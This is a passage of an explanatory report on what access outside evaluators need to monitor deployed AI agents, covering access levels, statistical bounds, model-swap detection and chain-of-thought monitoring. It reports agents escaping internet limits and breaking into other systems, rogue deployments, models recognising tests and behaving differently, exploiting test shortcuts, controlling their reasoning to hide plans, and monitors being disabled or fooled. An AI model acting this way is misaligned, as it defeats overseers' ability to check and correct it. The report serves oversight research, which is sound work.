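# What access outside evaluators need to monitor deployed AI agents credibly

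## What are the levels of access, and what must an outside monitor be able to show?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or email. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. For example, a coding agent takes a bug report from a programmer, searches the company's code, edits some files, runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits again and submits the change for review. If it does something harmful, it may do so at any step and leave no trace in the finished change. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise concluded from an international exercise in testing agents that the steps matter as much as the outcome, since an agent can behave unsafely on the way to a harmless result.

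A deployed agent is one in real use. Deployment is external when customers run the agent and internal when the company that built it does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts any use of AI models in a developer's own research, development and operations as internal. Outsiders know little about either kind of deployment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agent products, started from the observation that nobody had clear answers to basic questions such as who builds the most influential agents and in which fields people use them.

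Internal use is even harder to see, and it carries its own risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked at agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but not the means to make them highly robust. A rogue deployment is a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Charnock and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

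An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests or monitors the developer's models and reports what it finds. Most have tested models before release, through an API (a programming interface that accepts requests and returns outputs), with no view of the developer's live systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, once a system is in at least partial working operation. It treats tests before release as valuable but limited, because they mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out what real users do, and because the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs. Some models also detect that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), which raises the suspicion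 that they act differently elsewhere. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), the announcement of this year's International AI Safety Report, states more firmly that some models can tell testing from real use and can change their behaviour accordingly.

Findings also become outdated. A coding agent that passed its tests in March may run on a new model in April, or have permission to use a new tool. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose checking more often where things change faster, with a deep review of a company's governance once or twice a year, a fresh review after a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the system's behaviour.

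### Five kinds of access to one coding agent

How much an evaluator can learn depends on what the developer lets it access. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing and computer security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version that most later writers on AI cite.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing else. With the coding agent, an evaluator could prepare a small repository that contains a bug and a file of passwords, tell the agent to fix the bug and leave the passwords alone, and see what it returns.

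Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's working. This may include the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer or action. There the evaluator might read that the agent considered opening the password file and decided against it, or that it remarked on how much the repository looked like a test. The view may also include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, or some of the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

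White-box access is full access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations and its gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the result. It also lets an evaluator retrain the model. For example, an evaluator could briefly train the coding agent on examples of password theft to find out whether it has a skill that ordinary prompts failed to bring out.

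Deployment records are the logs of real use: prompts, tool calls, actions, monitor alerts and incident files. The evaluator uses them to examine what the agent has already done, without staging any tests. For example, it can search last month's sessions for every time the agent opened a password file and check whether an alert followed.

Company information covers documents, code, training data, internal test results and conversations with staff. Casper and colleagues call access to this information "outside-the-box" access. For the coding agent, it would include the written rule on which files the agent may open and a conversation with the engineer who knows the exceptions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received this kind of information through existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

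### The trouble with "grey-box"

Casper and colleagues allowed for "many corresponding shades of grey", and the word has since come to cover things that have little in common.

Chain of thought is the clearest example of papers defining the levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) lists the raw chain of thought under black-box access, and says that black-box evaluators see outputs "sometimes alongside chains-of-thought". The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) puts chain of thought under grey-box access, together with samples of internal logs, but the paper's description of its lowest audit level lists chain of thought alongside black-box access to the API. The papers also classify fine-tuning, which means training a model further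 on new examples, differently. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. *Expanding External Access* counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserves white-box for evaluators who may also rewrite the loss function, the formula that defines the goal of training.

Other authors use "grey-box" differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a grey-box investigator has the serving logs, prompts and tool-call traces but cannot see inside the model. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) departs further from the original sense, using the term for an evaluator with extra knowledge of the client's setting, such as its institutional rules and user profiles. The meaning of "white-box" also varies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include access to the training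 data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically does not include it.

A company that announces "grey-box access" might be offering only log-probabilities or only logs of real use. The difference matters because weights and logs provide different evidence, and more of one does not make up for having none of the other. The forensics paper describes a financial firm that uses an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can use its logs to trace which prompts and retrieved documents preceded the bad advice, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with only the outputs must infer the cause, with much lower confidence.

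From here on, the colours therefore refer only to how far an evaluator can see into the model. Chain of thought counts as grey-box because it shows part of the model's working, not just its output. Full retraining counts as white-box access. Deployment records and company information are not part of this scale, and an evaluator may have either with any level of access to the model, or with none.

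### Model, information and time

The January taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues remains useful because it separates three things that companies tend to bundle together: access to the model, information about the model, and the time an evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes what the level below it provides. They match the levels to three readings of the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

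| | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries through an API; checkpoints (copies saved during training); a version without training to refuse harmful requests; chain of thought; a switch for the safety filters | System prompt; the agent's tools and permissions; topics in the training data; performance of the safety filters; the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
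| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks its words; log-probabilities; responses of the safety filters | Non-public tool configurations; settings used when the model runs; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; the safety filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data; design of the software around the model; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

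By this report's definitions, AL1, the lowest level, is already partly grey-box. It also requires more time than some evaluators get. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had about a week, roughly a quarter of the time AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access, the highest level, on a closed model. They thought companies could clearly provide AL2.

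A company can partly make up for limited access on one dimension by giving more on another. For example, log-probabilities reduce the noise in a result, so an evaluator who has them needs fewer runs and less time. But a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, remains very hard to find from queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Extensive documentation is also of little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read it.

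A larger gap for monitoring is that none of the scheme's three levels includes logs of real use. The scheme is meant for testing dangerous capabilities before release. An evaluator with everything in AL3 could examine the coding agent thoroughly and still not know what it did in customers' repositories last week. The longer inventory of access types in *Frontier AI Auditing* does list system logs and the dashboards a company uses to monitor its models in production, so the omission reflects the January paper's purpose and not a general view that evaluators shouldn't see logs.

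### The claims a monitor may have to check

Whether access is sufficient depends on what the evaluator is supposed to confirm or refute. "Our agent is safe" is too vague for either. Companies' more specific statements mostly come down to one of five claims, given here for the coding agent:

- The agent can do X, or cannot. It can, say, break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it runs code.
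- It does X at most at a given rate. In no more than one task in 10,000 does it delete a failing test in place of fixing the bug.
- It has not done X in real use. It has never sent a customer's code to an outside address.
- The company's own monitors would notice X. If the agent did send code out, an alert would reach someone able to stop it.
- The agent in use is the one that was tested.

These claims require different evidence. One escape from the sandbox proves that the agent can escape, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt might have succeeded. Estimating a rate requires counting all uses, not just the bad ones, and the sampled tasks have to resemble the tasks in real use. Experiments on the model can't establish what happened in real use, because that is a claim about the past.

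A month without alerts is as consistent with a monitor that misses harmful acts as with a well-behaved agent. Evaluators therefore need to estimate the share of harmful acts that would raise an alert, which requires testing the monitor on real or staged harmful acts. Charnock and colleagues ask whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reviews and escalates the flags. They doubt that outsiders can scrutinise this meaningfully without embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer for a period.

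All the evidence from tests depends on the last claim on the list. If the agent in use differs from the one tested, the results describe a product that nobody is running. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build statistical signatures of a model's behaviour and use them to compare the audited copy with the deployed one. For an agent, matching the models is not enough, since the same weights can behave quite differently with a different system prompt and wider permissions.

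METR's conclusion about rogue deployments combines three kinds of claims. "Means" refers to the harmful actions agents could take, which is a claim about capability. "Motive" refers to whether they might attempt those actions, which is close to a claim about rates. "Opportunity" refers to whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards, a claim that rests in part on the company's monitors. Concluding that agents plausibly could have started a rogue deployment does not establish that any did.

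### When a finding deserves belief

A finding is credible if the evidence bears on the claim, the evaluator could have found the opposite, and outsiders can judge what the company withheld. Suppose a developer says that its coding agent has never deleted a customer's files without permission. The developer gives an evaluator the logs of 500 sessions, and none contains such a deletion.

These records are the right kind of evidence because they come from real use, which is what the claim is about. Five hundred clean runs in a laboratory would not have been enough. Relying on them would be what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction error", which means treating a partial or simplified object of study as if it were enough to judge the whole.

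If the developer picked the 500 sessions, the evaluator might not have been able to find a deletion, because the developer could have left out any session that contained one. If the evaluator drew them at random from the complete set, it could have found a deletion, but not reliably. If one session in 10,000 contained a deletion, a random sample of 500 would miss every case about 95% of the time. The sample supports a claim that deletions are uncommon, but falls far short of showing that they never happen.

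The same condition applies to tests. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's behaviour on exactly those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. An honest evaluator may also miss a problem because they lack the access to find it. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for their lowest level of audit is that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They add that an audit at this level cannot detect intentional concealment or abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out. The conclusion is defensible because it states how long the auditors tested and what access they had. A press release that shortened it to "cannot assist with cyberattacks" would claim something the auditors had no way to check.

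Casper and colleagues concluded that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For the 500 sessions, a reader would need to know how many sessions there were in all, who drew the sample, and what the developer redacted before publication. METR's report on the four companies provides some of this information. In it, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text says so. METR also disclosed that "important" was its own subjective judgment and that some supporting detail had been removed without a note. Any company could also have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process and dropped out.

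## What can an evaluator establish by querying the agent alone?

An evaluator who can only send tasks to the coding agent and look at the results can prove that a behaviour is possible by seeing it once. Many runs without misbehaviour show only that it is rare on similar tasks. An agent that leaves the password file alone in a thousand test runs could still open it many times a day if customers start the agent a million times a day.

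Even when an agent appears to succeed at a task, evaluators need to examine how it did so. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's tests of the company's GPT-5.4. The model initially seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded those successes.

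### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of tasks, and the evaluator runs n independent tests on tasks of the same kind. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, the evaluator looks for the p at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

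p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

With 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so an agent that runs a million times a day could still fail about 300 times a day, though the true number may well be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs. Even the weaker claim that the agent deletes a failing test in no more than one task in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean runs. If each run takes an hour, that is more than three years of agent time, though an evaluator can run many copies at once.

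The trials also need to be independent. An evaluator who writes 100 tasks and runs each of them 100 times has 10,000 results from only 100 tasks. Suppose the agent fails on one kind of task, which makes up 1 in 200 tasks, and handles the rest perfectly. A random sample of 100 tasks would miss that kind about 60% of the time, however often the evaluator repeated each task.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to forecast risk across many more queries. They note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They first measure how likely each query is to produce a bad output, rather than recording only whether it did so once, because a query that looks harmless may produce dangerous instructions once in 500 attempts. They then fit a line to how the risk rises among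 the ten riskiest queries and extend it to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

The forecast improves on counting failures, but an evaluator without log-probabilities would have to sample each query many times. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, avoided this in most of their experiments by reading the probabilities directly from the model. The forecast also rests on the same assumption as the rule of three, that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in real use.

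### Why agents strain that assumption

For a chatbot that answers short questions, an evaluator can write test questions that closely resemble real ones. An agent's behaviour also depends on its memory and on what it encounters while working. The coding agent may work for hours in a repository of 100,000 files, with notes from last week's session in its memory and a colleague editing the same code. At step 200 it may read a web page the evaluator has never seen. Running 10,000 tests with ten files and an empty memory would bound the failure rate only for jobs under those conditions.

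Results also depend on the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness. It includes the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let a model carry out a task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long cybersecurity exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to retain the relevant parts. An evaluator with a plainer harness would have underestimated the model. In tests by UK AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises reporting such a score as a lower bound. To claim that its agent cannot do something, a developer needs an upper bound, which no harness or budget provides.

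Charnock and colleagues point out that when evaluators can query only the public product, its safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful.

### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, puts this in doubt. A model may behave better in a test than in deployment because it expects someone to check, or worse because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real.

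One way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it a transcript and ask which it is. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best result in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which builds on it.

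Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including coding sessions that developers had published. They chose the questions separately for each model because wording that worked well on one model sometimes did no better than chance on another. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top.

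These numbers come from public transcripts, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Li and colleagues also found that about 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts came from which model had written them, enough to change the ranking of the models. They treat their results as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked directly is unlikely to do so unprompted. But that holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

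Another approach is to search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the share of tests in which the model made such remarks rose from 20% to 80%. Anthropic reports that its later Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models. But the absence of such remarks proves little, since Anthropic writes that the awareness of another recent model, Mythos 5, is significant and "not always verbalized".

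How much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test is less settled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by inserting or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Anthropic likewise saw only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5. The null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because if a model often recognises a test without saying so, it may also be aware of the test in many of the runs where it doesn't mention one.

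Some evaluators have decided they can't interpret their own results. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which included scenarios of blackmail and attempted murder. In its report, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that the model often remarked on being tested and probably knew it in other cases too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

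Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It didn't, and it got every answer right on two sets of questions. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found clear signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in samples without the threat. An evaluator who could only query the model would have seen the perfect scores and had no reason to doubt them.

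A querying evaluator can partly address this by measuring how recognisable the test is and publishing that number next to the result, as Li and colleagues recommend. Stronger remedies need more access. Building tests from real sessions requires the logs, and adjusting a model's activations so that it acts as it would in real use requires white-box access.

### Is it still the same model?

Queries work better for checking whether the deployed model is still the one that someone tested. Models sometimes change without notice, and not only through dishonesty. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

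*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a general way to check whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. The evaluator sends the same prompts to both and collects several answers from each. The evaluator then compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same token. If the models are the same, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source. To test whether a gap is due to chance, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and check how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

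In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, this test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every check. The paper discloses this and states that the company knew nothing of the audit beforehand.)

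Chauvin and colleagues made checking for changes to a model cheap enough to do hourly, at a cost of about 52 cents per service per year. They look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so an answer that used to alternate between the two words settles on one. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public list of changes confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first word of output.

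A provider that wants to deceive can defeat most of these tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several ways in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* A quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision and is cheaper to run, wrote text so similar to the original's that trained classifiers did no better than chance at telling them apart. When the provider sent just a fifth of requests to the quantized copy, the test by Gao and colleagues detected the swap about as often as it would raise a false alarm. A provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and pass only those to the genuine model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) counters this with everyday questions that the auditor makes up at the time of the audit, but its method is not guaranteed to catch a provider that imitates the genuine model's answers.

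Honest providers can also make it hard to verify which model an agent runs. A company may switch off the coding agent's reasoning for simple jobs or rewrite its system prompt without changing the model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six existing tests on an honest service that ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Three of the tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, wrongly concluded that the service was running a different model every time reasoning was off. On coding tasks, some of the honest configurations behaved less like the default than altered copies of the model did, including a copy with its refusals removed. Making the tests tolerant enough to accept those configurations would therefore also let through a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

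To reduce false accusations, Lu and colleagues propose listing every configuration the provider may use, collecting reference answers for each, and rejecting the service only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. In their own measurements, this cut the rate of false accusations on the Qwen model from 68.6% to 1.4%. But the list of permitted configurations is company information, and an evaluator can't get it by querying the agent.

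Evaluators also cannot determine the cause of a mismatch from the mismatch alone. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. One Google model answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Of the 24 services they checked, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. They treat a failed test as evidence that the model was swapped, but not as proof, and they note that a pass holds only for the period in which they measured.

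All these tests also need a trustworthy reference. For a closed model, that is normally the developer's own service, so the tests can catch a reseller serving a different model but not the developer doing the same. An evaluator can partly get around this by saving the model's answers during the original safety tests and comparing them with later ones. For agents that work inside the developer, the evaluator can query only what the developer connects, and the answers can't prove that employees use the same version.

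### Casper and colleagues against O'Neil

When Casper and colleagues first argued against black-box audits in January 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mostly on queries, with some documentation. They listed five weaknesses. Auditors can't search the vast number of possible inputs, so they guess which ones matter and miss jailbreaks and hidden triggers. They can't examine parts of the system separately, such as the model without its output filter. Their results depend on the queries they choose and can mislead. Explanations of a system's decisions are unreliable when they rely on outputs alone. Finally, the findings offer little help to the people who have to fix any problems.

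Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor, replied on her blog mathbabe in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that all five points were wrong. She argues that auditors should determine whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find out where and why. For example, it is enough for an auditor to show that a health-care algorithm treats black patients badly. An auditor who is also paid for repairs has a reason to look for problems that are easy to repair. She also thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. Instead of guessing at inputs, she uses all the historical data she can get, which show how the system treated actual people.

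The full history of real decisions in this last answer counts as deployment records, and an auditor who has it knows far more than one who can only send queries. O'Neil is therefore defending audits that lack access to the model's internals but have more than queries to work with. The difference matters when a company is willing to cheat. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), if a model's gap between two groups exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point, a provider can hide the excess in a balanced audit of 400 queries by changing two answers. The provider would find it harder to change last year's decisions that its customers remember, although it could still leave some of them out of the data.

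O'Neil is right about claims that concern how often a common and visible harm occurs. If a lender's algorithm makes 100,000 similar decisions a year, the outcomes show whether it treats one group worse, and inspecting the weights would add little. Outcomes also show how often the coding agent's changes break customers' software. An evaluator who can only query the agent has to estimate that rate from test tasks, and the estimate is only as good as the tasks' resemblance to customers' work.

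Casper and colleagues are right about claims that past outcomes can't settle, including any claim that the agent is unable to do something. A hidden trigger doesn't show up in the record of past outcomes until someone uses it, and if a single failure would be disastrous, waiting for outcomes is too dangerous. O'Neil accepts a system that consistently passes a good set of tests. That is reasonable for a loan formula, which can't detect an audit, but an agent that recognises tests could pass them all and behave differently in deployment.

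Querying the agent alone can't verify claims about one part of the system, such as that the company's monitors would notice a theft of code. An evaluator can tell the agent to send a customer's code to an outside address and see that nothing arrives, but can't see why. The model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the transfer, or a monitor may have alerted an employee who stopped it. If the model refused, the monitor had nothing to catch, so the test didn't show whether it works.

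## What does a partial view of the model add?

When the coding agent fails to send a customer's code to an outside address, its raw chain of thought may show why. The agent may have written that the order looked like theft and that it would refuse, or it may have tried the transfer and then tried to understand an error message. Charnock and colleagues consider this text useful in capability tests for distinguishing a refusal or poor effort from a real limit of the model's ability. Some services show only a summary of the reasoning, which can convey the agent's plan but omit the one remark that matters, such as a comment that the repository looks like a test. The evaluator can't tell what is missing.

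The chain of thought can explain a single run, but log-probabilities are more useful to an evaluator for estimating how often the agent would take a very rare action.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Even when a run is clean, log-probabilities show how close the agent came to doing something else.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often the agent would write the word "delete" in a three-word command, with one token per word. In the first run it writes three other words, but the log-probabilities show that the chance of "delete" was 2 in a million at the first position, 1 in a million at the second and 3 in a million at the third. In the second run the chances are 1, 0 and 1 in a million. The chances add up to 6 in a million for the first run and 2 in a million for the second, so the average is 4 in a million. If the word does appear in a run, the sum stops at that position.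 Two runs give only a rough estimate, but the method is right on average and becomes more precise with more runs. An evaluator who only counted appearances would need about 750,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the word even once.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used this method to find the true probability of words as rare as one in a billion. Counting how often such a word appeared would have taken about 100 billion runs to get within roughly 10%. The method requires the probability of a word the model did not choose, so it won't work with an interface that returns probabilities only for the words the model wrote or for the few most likely words.

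The evaluator can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer by running the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, as Jones and colleagues did for many of their forecasts. But a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many wordings, and any one wording may be far less likely than all of them combined. To estimate how often a model would give useful instructions in any wording, Jones and colleagues had to go back to sampling, with 100 to 500 answers per query.

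Another method is to sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Say the copy gives a harmful answer in 50 of 500 samples, and the log-probabilities show that the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of those answers. Each one counts as 1/10,000 of an answer, so the estimate for the original is 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 500, or one in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated rates of around one in 10,000 this way from 500 samples. Across the paper's tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful answers from the original model.

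Angell and colleagues also showed that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. They made their altered copies by adjusting activations, which requires white-box access, but they mention fine-tuning as an alternative. An evaluator with a fine-tuning interface and log-probabilities for both versions could therefore try the same method.

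### Why this is harder for an agent

An agent that steals code has to find the file, open it and send it, perhaps over dozens of steps. The log-probabilities show a realistic chance of sending the file only in runs where the agent has already opened it, and those may be rare too. Yang and colleagues met a small version of this problem when they looked for several words in a set order, because a run could then contribute to the estimate only after the earlier words had appeared.

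Correcting for an altered copy also gets less reliable as the text gets longer, because the correction multiplies one factor for every token. If the original's and the copy's probabilities differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the correction after 1,000 tokens is a factor of about 21,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. The agent's path also depends on web pages, error messages and colleagues' edits, whose probabilities don't appear in the model's outputs.

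The experiments so far have been much shorter or simpler than a real coding session. The longest outputs in Yang and colleagues' main tests had 50 tokens, and Jones and colleagues tested misaligned actions only as multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can use log-probabilities to support a claim about how often the agent would issue a particular command in a particular situation, but not yet about how often it would steal code over a day's work.

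### Selected activations and fine-tuning

Activations can indicate where an unfinished answer is heading. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use them to decide which answers to continue when estimating how often a rare outcome occurs. They start many answers at once, pause at intervals and group the unfinished answers by their activations. They then copy answers in groups that have few, since these may be heading towards the rare outcome, and drop some from groups that have many. The copies split the original's weight, so if an answer that counts for 1/100 of the total becomes ten copies, each counts for 1/1,000. If the activations are a poor guide, the estimate is noisier but still right on average.

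Other methods use activations to estimate the probability of events that no sample contains, and these depend more on assumptions. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fitted a distribution to what they observed inside models of one to four layers and extended it into the tail. This beat plain sampling but generally did worse than searching for inputs that produced the rare output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that one such method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats parts of the activations as independent when they may not be. They note that a cautious auditor might prefer an overestimate. An evaluator who receives only selected activations also depends on the company to select informative ones.

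Fine-tuning through an interface lets an evaluator train a copy of the model without seeing its weights. Charnock and colleagues expect this to give a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. They specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning because an interface that rejected harmful examples would block the most important tests.

In a research note for METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) used fine-tuning to test whether models can control what they write in their chain of thought. A model with that ability could leave out incriminating plans. Nishimura-Gasparian gave four open models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid a certain word or write only in capitals. On average, they complied 2.9% of the time at first and 8.8% after training on just 240 examples from a different set of such instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian takes this as a sign that the models already had some of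 the ability and prompts had failed to bring it out. The rate was still low, and the experiment didn't test whether monitors became worse at catching misbehaviour.

### Monitors with and without the reasoning

In 2025 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for monitorability, which is roughly how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning why it acted as it did. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three types. In an intervention test, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the model's behaviour changes and whether a monitor can find the reason in the text. In a process test, a problem can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor must work out which one the model used. In an outcome-property test, researchers know something about the output in advance, and the monitor looks for signs that the model relied on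 it.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran intervention tests on small open models. In most of the tasks, they gave the model the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and a monitor judged whether the reasoning acknowledged using it. The score adjusts for questions the model would have got right without the guess. If a model is right 20% of the time without the guess and 80% with it, at least three-quarters of its correct answers with the guess are due to the guess. If the monitor finds an acknowledgement in 45% of all those correct answers, the score is 45 ÷ 75, or 60%. When not told to hide anything, the seven models they compared had average scores between 67% and 81%.

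Seeing an agent's reasoning helps a monitor most when the agent's actions look innocent. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors that saw only an agent's actions with monitors that also saw its chain of thought. The second kind did better when the agent mentioned a hidden side task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls. The paper still uses action-only monitors for its main results, because they work even when the reasoning is unavailable or untrustworthy. A monitor's strength relative to the agent also mattered in an experiment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, in which agents pursued a side task alongside an ordinary one.

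A METR researcher working inside Anthropic also played the part of the agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This is a good argument for reading an agent's reasoning, if the agent has to write down its plans as the researcher did.

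### What the reasoning can leave out

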